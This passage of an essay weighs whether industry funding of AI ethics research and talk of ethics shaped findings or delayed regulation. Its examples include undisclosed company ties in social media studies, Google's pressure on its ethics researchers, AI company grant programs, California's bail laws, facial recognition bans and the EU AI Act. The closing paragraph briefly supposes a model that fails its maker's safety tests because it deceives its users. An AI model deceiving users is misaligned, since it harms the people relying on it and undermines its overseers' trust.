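Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring an effect in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and checked whether any author had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

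Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Researchers with ties also helped decide what the journals published. Academic editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those papers disclosed the editor's ties.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit a company that preferred to discuss its users' mistakes rather than its own design. But the study doesn't show whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to people whose interests already suited the companies. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech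 Research*, call the latter "industrial selection", and stress that it works even when every scientist involved is honest.

Ochigame alleges this kind of skew in claiming that most well-funded work on ethical AI suits the companies. To test the claim, someone would have to sort AI ethics papers by funding and by whether they favor adjusting a technology or restricting it. The social media result makes the claim more plausible. However, social media researchers often depend on the platforms for data, whereas a philosopher can object to facial recognition without data from Amazon.

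### An audit the company paid for

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, look closely at a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software from a company called Pymetrics. The company funded the university team and agreed with it which criteria the audit would cover. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. FAccT's sponsors have included foundations such as Ford and MacArthur as well as companies, but at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms.

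The auditors found that the software met the "four-fifths" guideline in American employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Young and colleagues accept that a fully independent team might have got the same result. But they object that the auditors tested the software against the company's definition of fairness without questioning that definition, and so never asked whether employers should use such software to screen applicants at all.

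This is good evidence that a sponsor limited the questions, because the auditors disclosed the arrangement in their paper. Young and colleagues also argue that the conference's approval helped the company market its product as "independently audited". The company post they cite dates from May 2020, the year before the conference, so the audit was evidently useful to Pymetrics before FAccT published it. One paper can't show how common such arrangements are at FAccT. The conference didn't require full disclosure of funding during review in 2021, but it added more detailed disclosures the following year.

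### Pressure on Google's own researchers

Google provides the clearest case of a company interfering with findings. In 2020 it began an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics", according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). The company asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face analysis. In at least three cases, it asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

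Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reports that a senior Google manager, reviewing a study of software that recommends content, told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges". A draft that Reuters reviewed raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization, but the published version replaced that passage.

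Google intervened more bluntly in the work of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led its ethical AI team. They had written a paper on the risks of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that in November 2020 a vice president ordered the team to retract it. She sent back a six-page document addressing the criticisms she had been able to gather. The vice president replied by asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Gebru also said of earlier work that, after talks with public relations and policy staff, "they watered down the research results a lot."

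Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, wrote that the paper had gaps and left out relevant literature. But missing citations are a common fault that authors can correct, and Gebru said nobody offered her the chance. Google maintained that she had resigned. It dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules.

Gebru and Mitchell were employees, however, and Google has no such authority over a professor who holds one of its grants. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that companies may put grant applications through similar public relations checks, but they give no example. Gebru and Mitchell's paper still came out at FAccT in 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", even though Google's subsidiary DeepMind was among the conference's sponsors that year.

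Companies can also influence findings through technical choices that look unremarkable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 paper compares two studies involving Meta. One, on whether Facebook benefits well-being, counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. The other, a collaboration with academics on the 2020 election, found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Trump. After a correction for the number of things the researchers had tested, that result had a value of 0.076, and they reported it as not significant. It would have counted as significant under the first study's 10% threshold. The correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone chose the standards to suit Meta, but it does show that the choice of standard can decide whether a result counts as significant.

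### Funded research that opposed deployment

Some researchers at the institutions in Ochigame's essay opposed deployment. In *Interventions over Predictions*, a 2018 FAccT paper, Chelsea Barabas, Ito, Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Klein Center and two others argued that courts should not use machine learning to predict who will commit crimes. They wanted researchers to use it to study what drives people to crime, so that the state could address the causes. The paper directly challenges the idea that better data can fix risk scores, and it came from the two institutions that anchored the fund. But technology companies could easily tolerate it, since they had little to lose if courts stopped using risk scores in bail decisions.

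AI Now's 2019 report is harder for Ochigame to explain. It called on regulators to ban the use of affect recognition, software that supposedly reads emotions from faces or voices, in important decisions about people's lives. It also called on governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. AI Now published these demands, which are restrictive in Ochigame's sense, in December 2019, the same month Ochigame's essay listed it among the institutes with company ties. Company money evidently didn't prevent an institute from asking for limits on the companies' own products.

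Defenders of the deflection argument reply that a sponsor gains more credit from a critic than from an admirer. Young and colleagues give an example from the 2020 FAccT meeting in Barcelona. Google's ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair where activist groups, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, had tables. They call the fair the conference's most successful showcase for activists, and add that it lent Google "a radical valence" among the people who attended.

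That may well be true of a flower shop in Barcelona. As a general reply, though, it fits too many outcomes, as does Phan and colleagues' account of ethics as capital. To be a claim about the world, it has to predict that the sponsor gains more in reputation than it loses from the criticism. One could test this by giving some legislators a critical report with the sponsor's name on it and others the same report without the name. If those who saw the name trusted the company no more, and were just as ready to restrict its product, the sponsorship gave the company no protection. It would also count against the reply if a company kept funding an institute whose report had led to a costly ban.

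### The current grants

AI companies now fund outside research on a much larger scale than the 2017 fund did. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, committed $200 million to studies of how society should prepare for AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million. Anthropic says an earlier program offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000. The company set the five priorities, which draw partly on policies it had already proposed. They include policies that could cost it money, such as taxes on AI profits and computing. But all five priorities are about helping people adapt to AI, and none covers whether governments should slow or restrict its deployment. Anthropic will consider proposals outside the list, though it is less likely to fund them. Cailin O'Connor,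 a philosopher of science who co-wrote both of the Bak-Coleman papers, responded with *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), which asks what the "funding-starved social sciences" will lose by accepting the money.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also pays for policy work. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for 14 projects. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation, two think tanks that work on American economic policy. The company invited them to challenge its proposals as well as develop them.

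OpenAI's grants for health research have drawn sharper criticism. In December 2025 the company offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, and it received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, noted that the grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918. OpenAI also withheld its records of how people use ChatGPT, which Matias and Epps thought would contribute most to the science. They argued that the company doesn't need to influence anyone's findings, because small studies without good data produce inconclusive results while legislators see a company that appears to be acting responsibly.

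Grant sizes have since changed, and OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers up to $1 million per project, from a total of $5 million. Applicants must show that they can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not these favor AI companies. But OpenAI's own experts and advisors choose the recipients, partly by how well a project complements the company's internal research, and the call doesn't promise access to usage records. Recipients must send OpenAI a final report, but are only encouraged to publish their results, so OpenAI could be the only one to see a study that finds harm. If OpenAI published a list of every project it funds, outsiders could at least see which ones never published results.

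## Did talk of ethics weaken or delay the law?

Companies could shape a whole field of research without changing any law. To show that they also weakened the law, one would need to identify a restriction that legislators would probably have passed, or passed sooner, if nobody had offered them ethics instead. This can't be tested directly, but it helps to know the order of events, whether a stricter bill was available, and who defeated it.

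### California's bail law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (S.B. 10, 2018), the subject of Ochigame's inside documents, would have ended money bail in the state from October 2019. Jails would have released most people arrested for misdemeanors within 12 hours, without scoring their risk. Court or county staff would have scored the others as low, medium or high risk. Staff could have released many low-risk people themselves, but no high-risk ones. After a hearing, a judge could have kept someone in jail until trial. The law already required that the scoring tools "minimize bias".

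Ochigame calls S.B. 10 a bill, but the governor signed it on August 28, 2018, and PAI's staff didn't ask members to contribute to a statement until November. The statement was for the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts and had to decide how they would apply the law. So PAI can't have persuaded the legislature against a stricter law, and at most could have affected the court rules. Other groups were already taking stronger positions. The ACLU's California affiliates criticized the law the day it was signed, according to the ACLU of Southern California. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* called for ending money bail without using risk scores.

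PAI's draft set out "minimum requirements for responsible deployment". The Media Lab researchers thought this conceded the main point, since requirements for deploying a tool imply that courts may deploy it. One warned Ito of "the risk of legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". Another backed the call to quit PAI and suggested giving the money the lab spent on it to groups doing more substantial work on prediction in the courts. Ito shared the worry that PAI would "water down" their points.

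Ochigame writes in The Intercept that PAI's staff answered the criticism with a "meek concession" that many experts thought courts could never justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. This concession appears almost word for word in Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the announcement of its report on the tools. But Ochigame doesn't mention that in the same announcement PAI advised policymakers to keep risk scores out of decisions to jail people unless they could work out standards that met ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements.

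The report, Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, found "serious shortcomings" in the tools. Partnership on AI (PAI) did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards for all ten of the report's requirements. The first requirement is that the data measure what the tool is supposed to predict. Arrest records show whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes, and PAI thought meeting this requirement would take major new data collection. It also urged legislators to compare risk scores with other possible reforms, not only with cash bail.

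PAI therefore opposed using the existing tools to detain people, but set terms for using better ones later. Peter Eckersley, who had helped to convene the group, acknowledged on his homepage that its members couldn't agree on whether such tools would ever be acceptable. To take the terms seriously, a court would have had to stop jailing people on the basis of these scores, perhaps for years, but it could instead treat the terms as a checklist.

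Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind a leading tool called the Public Safety Assessment, welcomed the report four days after it came out. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the report's "list of principles". The statement did not suggest that courts should stop using the Public Safety Assessment, which Judicial Council of California (2024) lists in eight counties of a state pilot program, including Los Angeles. A toolmaker's approval of the report supports the Media Lab researchers' fear that it would legitimize the tools. But the agreement may have been sincere, since Arnold Ventures had already published the tool's formula and PAI noted that some toolmakers shared parts of PAI's view on hearings.

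The bail industry and California voters decided what happened to the law. The industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put S.B. 10 on hold in January 2019, and spent $11 million on the campaign, according to LAist. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Bail companies had made use of the criticism of biased algorithms. In the official voter guide, which included the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 25* and the replies to it, opponents argued that "computer-based profiling" would discriminate against minorities and the poor.

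The vote kept cash bail but did not remove the tools. PPIC, a California research institute, had counted 49 of the state's 58 counties using them alongside bail. By April 2026 courts in all 58 were doing so, according to Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). The rules that took effect came from another law, S.B. 36, which the governor approved in October 2019. It requires agencies that use the tools to publish how scores are calculated and to "validate" each tool at least every three years. California Legislature (2019) defines validating a tool as measuring its accuracy and any bias. The law sets no level of bias at which a court must stop using a tool.

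This is moderate regulation of the kind Ochigame expected. But PAI can't have inspired it, since senators introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 36* (2019) on December 3, 2018, almost five months before PAI's report. PAI's founders also didn't sell the tools. The bail case is good evidence that a company-founded body preferred conditions to a ban, but no evidence that this preference changed the law.

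PAI's treatment of facial recognition, which its founders did sell, is more suspicious. When Access Now resigned in October 2020, it wrote that it wanted "red lines" and an outright ban on technologies such as facial recognition that enable mass surveillance, "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". VentureBeat (2020) reported that PAI had published educational material on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Its director, Terah Lyons, said PAI chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most impact. So PAI was willing to tell courts that they might have to give up other people's products, but stayed neutral about its founders' own. Still, belonging to PAI didn't stop the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) from leading or supporting bans on facial recognition.

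### Facial recognition

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition, but it did not apply to private companies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) noted. At least 16 more municipalities had followed within three years, by EFF's count. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never before seen communities put a moratorium on a surveillance technology. Communities usually debate a new police technology and then adopt it with promises of oversight, according to the journal.

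These bans count against the claim that talk of ethics kept restrictive law away, but in San Francisco and Boston vendors lost potential customers rather than existing ones. San Francisco had not been using the software in the years before its ban, according to the National League of Cities' *Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), and Boston officials said the same of their police when the city passed its ban in 2020.

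Washington state is the best case for the deflection argument, because legislators there could have passed a stricter bill. The ACLU of Washington supported two moratorium bills, one of which would have halted facial recognition while affected communities decided "if, and not just how" anyone should use it. The legislature instead passed S.B. 6280 in 2020. The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, was an employee of Microsoft, which had strongly supported the first version. The law required vendors to allow independent tests for accuracy and bias. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "an early and important model", according to Biometric Update, and said it would "accelerate market forces to address the risk of bias".

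Microsoft wanted other states to copy Washington's facial recognition law. Legislators in California, Idaho, Maryland and South Dakota introduced bills with some passages identical to Washington's, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, though none had advanced at the time. The Idaho sponsor had asked Microsoft for a draft. A Microsoft lobbyist circulated a draft in Hawaii, but legislators considered a moratorium instead.

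The language of ethics supplied the content of Washington's law, which included the tests for bias that companies had been promoting since 2018. But Microsoft got the law passed through ordinary lobbying, with a draft, a lobbyist and a friendly senator. There is also no sign that either moratorium bill had the votes to pass. Washington's association of sheriffs and police chiefs opposed S.B. 6280 too, so the police evidently expected it to constrain them. The law also didn't prevent stricter local rules, since King County, which includes Seattle, banned government use of facial recognition in 2021.

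Both sides could use research on bias. In *Gender Shades*, published in February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether commercial software could tell men from women in photographs. Error rates reached about 35% for darker-skinned women, compared with about 1% for lighter-skinned men. Powles had feared that such findings would lead only to better software. But the Boston councilor Ricardo Arroyo, who co-sponsored the ban, argued that biases like these made the technology unfit for use, The Next Web reported. In Oakland, the council president cited Buolamwini's later study of Amazon's software when arguing for a ban, according to Biometric Update. Buolamwini (2019) cited both studies in testimony that the ACLU of Massachusetts published.

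Powles and Ochigame were therefore wrong if they thought talk of bias always helps the vendor. Talk of bias helped make the case for bans while the software was bad. But a council that banned facial recognition only for its errors would have little reason to keep the ban once vendors had fixed them. Campaigners in New York have an objection that still applies when the software is accurate. Madison Square Garden has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers who were suing it, which works only if the software identifies them correctly. In August 2026 the mayor's administration and a majority of the City Council supported a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces, according to Lane (2026), *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*.

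In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft went further than their principles had required. IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon stopped police use of its product for a year and asked Congress for rules on the technology's "ethical use", as EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) reported. Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", according to Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (2020). All three had kept selling facial recognition after publishing principles or bias tools, so the protests seem to have prompted the change, rather than the principles.

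Amazon extended its pause "until further notice" in May 2021, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). But most police departments were buying from lesser-known firms anyway, as the journalist Joseph Pisani noted that month, so the pauses did far less than a law would have. Congress still hasn't passed the law that Microsoft said it was waiting for. Five members reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would bar federal agencies from acquiring the technology and withhold grants from states without matching bans, according to Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026). Amazon's Ring subsidiary added facial recognition to its video doorbells in December 2025, a use that the pause on police sales didn't cover.

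### The European Union

In Europe, ethics guidelines came before the law. In April 2019, Metzinger wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the European Commission's expert group had asked him and a colleague to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that industry members objected to the term and that the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. According to Times Higher Education, he told a conference of university leaders that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" but also the "best thing we have on the planet right now".

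This would be the clearest example of ethics replacing law if the EU had not later legislated. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Commission proposed binding legislation in April 2021, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 5 prohibits social scoring, the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. One of Metzinger's red lines thus became law, with large fines for violations, but the other did not because the Act exempts military uses.

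The Act's preamble encourages people to draw on the principles of the 2019 guidelines when designing AI, which suggests that the guidelines helped to prepare the law. They may also have delayed it. Wagner asked in 2018 why the Commission didn't simply enforce existing rights, and the Commission spent the following year on voluntary guidance. However, no other large jurisdiction passed a comparable law sooner, and the Commission would have needed time to work out what to prohibit. Bietti's point that legislators need moral reasons for choosing one rule over another applies here, since the experts' argument about red lines was about what to ban.

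Companies have since sought delay more directly. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said that the technical standards weren't ready and that compliance was costly. The case for delay didn't depend on claiming that voluntary ethics could replace the rules. The proposal didn't change the prohibitions already in force.

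### Open lobbying in the United States

American AI companies also now argue about regulation largely in terms of cost and competition. In 2025 California considered S.B. 53, which required developers of the most advanced AI models to report on safety. It was milder than a bill the governor had vetoed the year before. According to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025), OpenAI still warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 environmental law that critics blame for California's housing shortage. Anthropic supported S.B. 53, saying that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and other AI companies were already doing, and that without it companies might put growth ahead of safety.

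The governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025. Ochigame's three options fit this dispute poorly. Anthropic's support is consistent with the prediction that companies will accept rules that place little burden on them, but OpenAI fought much the same rules. A theory about what "the industry" wants can't explain why two companies with similar products disagreed.

They disagreed about federal law too. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state AI laws for companies that voluntarily partnered with it. This resembles the arrangement Ochigame described, in which voluntary cooperation replaces enforceable rules, but OpenAI justified it mainly by competition with China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress was considering, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump ordered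 federal officials to challenge state AI laws that December.

Some of the same people have put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A company that can spend this much on elections has less need of an ethics center like the one in Munich, though it may still find one useful, so the deflection argument fits the politics of 2018 better than those of 2026.

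A voluntary standard could still restrain a company. For example, a developer might withhold a finished model because it failed the company's own safety tests. Ochigame's account does not easily explain such a case.

Even so, such a case could be weaker evidence than it looked. A model that failed because it deceived its users would also be a bad product, so the company would have commercial reasons to delay its release. S.B. 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and fines them for breaking it, so a company that had written the tests into its framework could also be fined for ignoring them. A better test of a voluntary rule would be whether a company refused to release a model that customers wanted, that would make money and that no law restricted, though the company could still change the rule before the next model.
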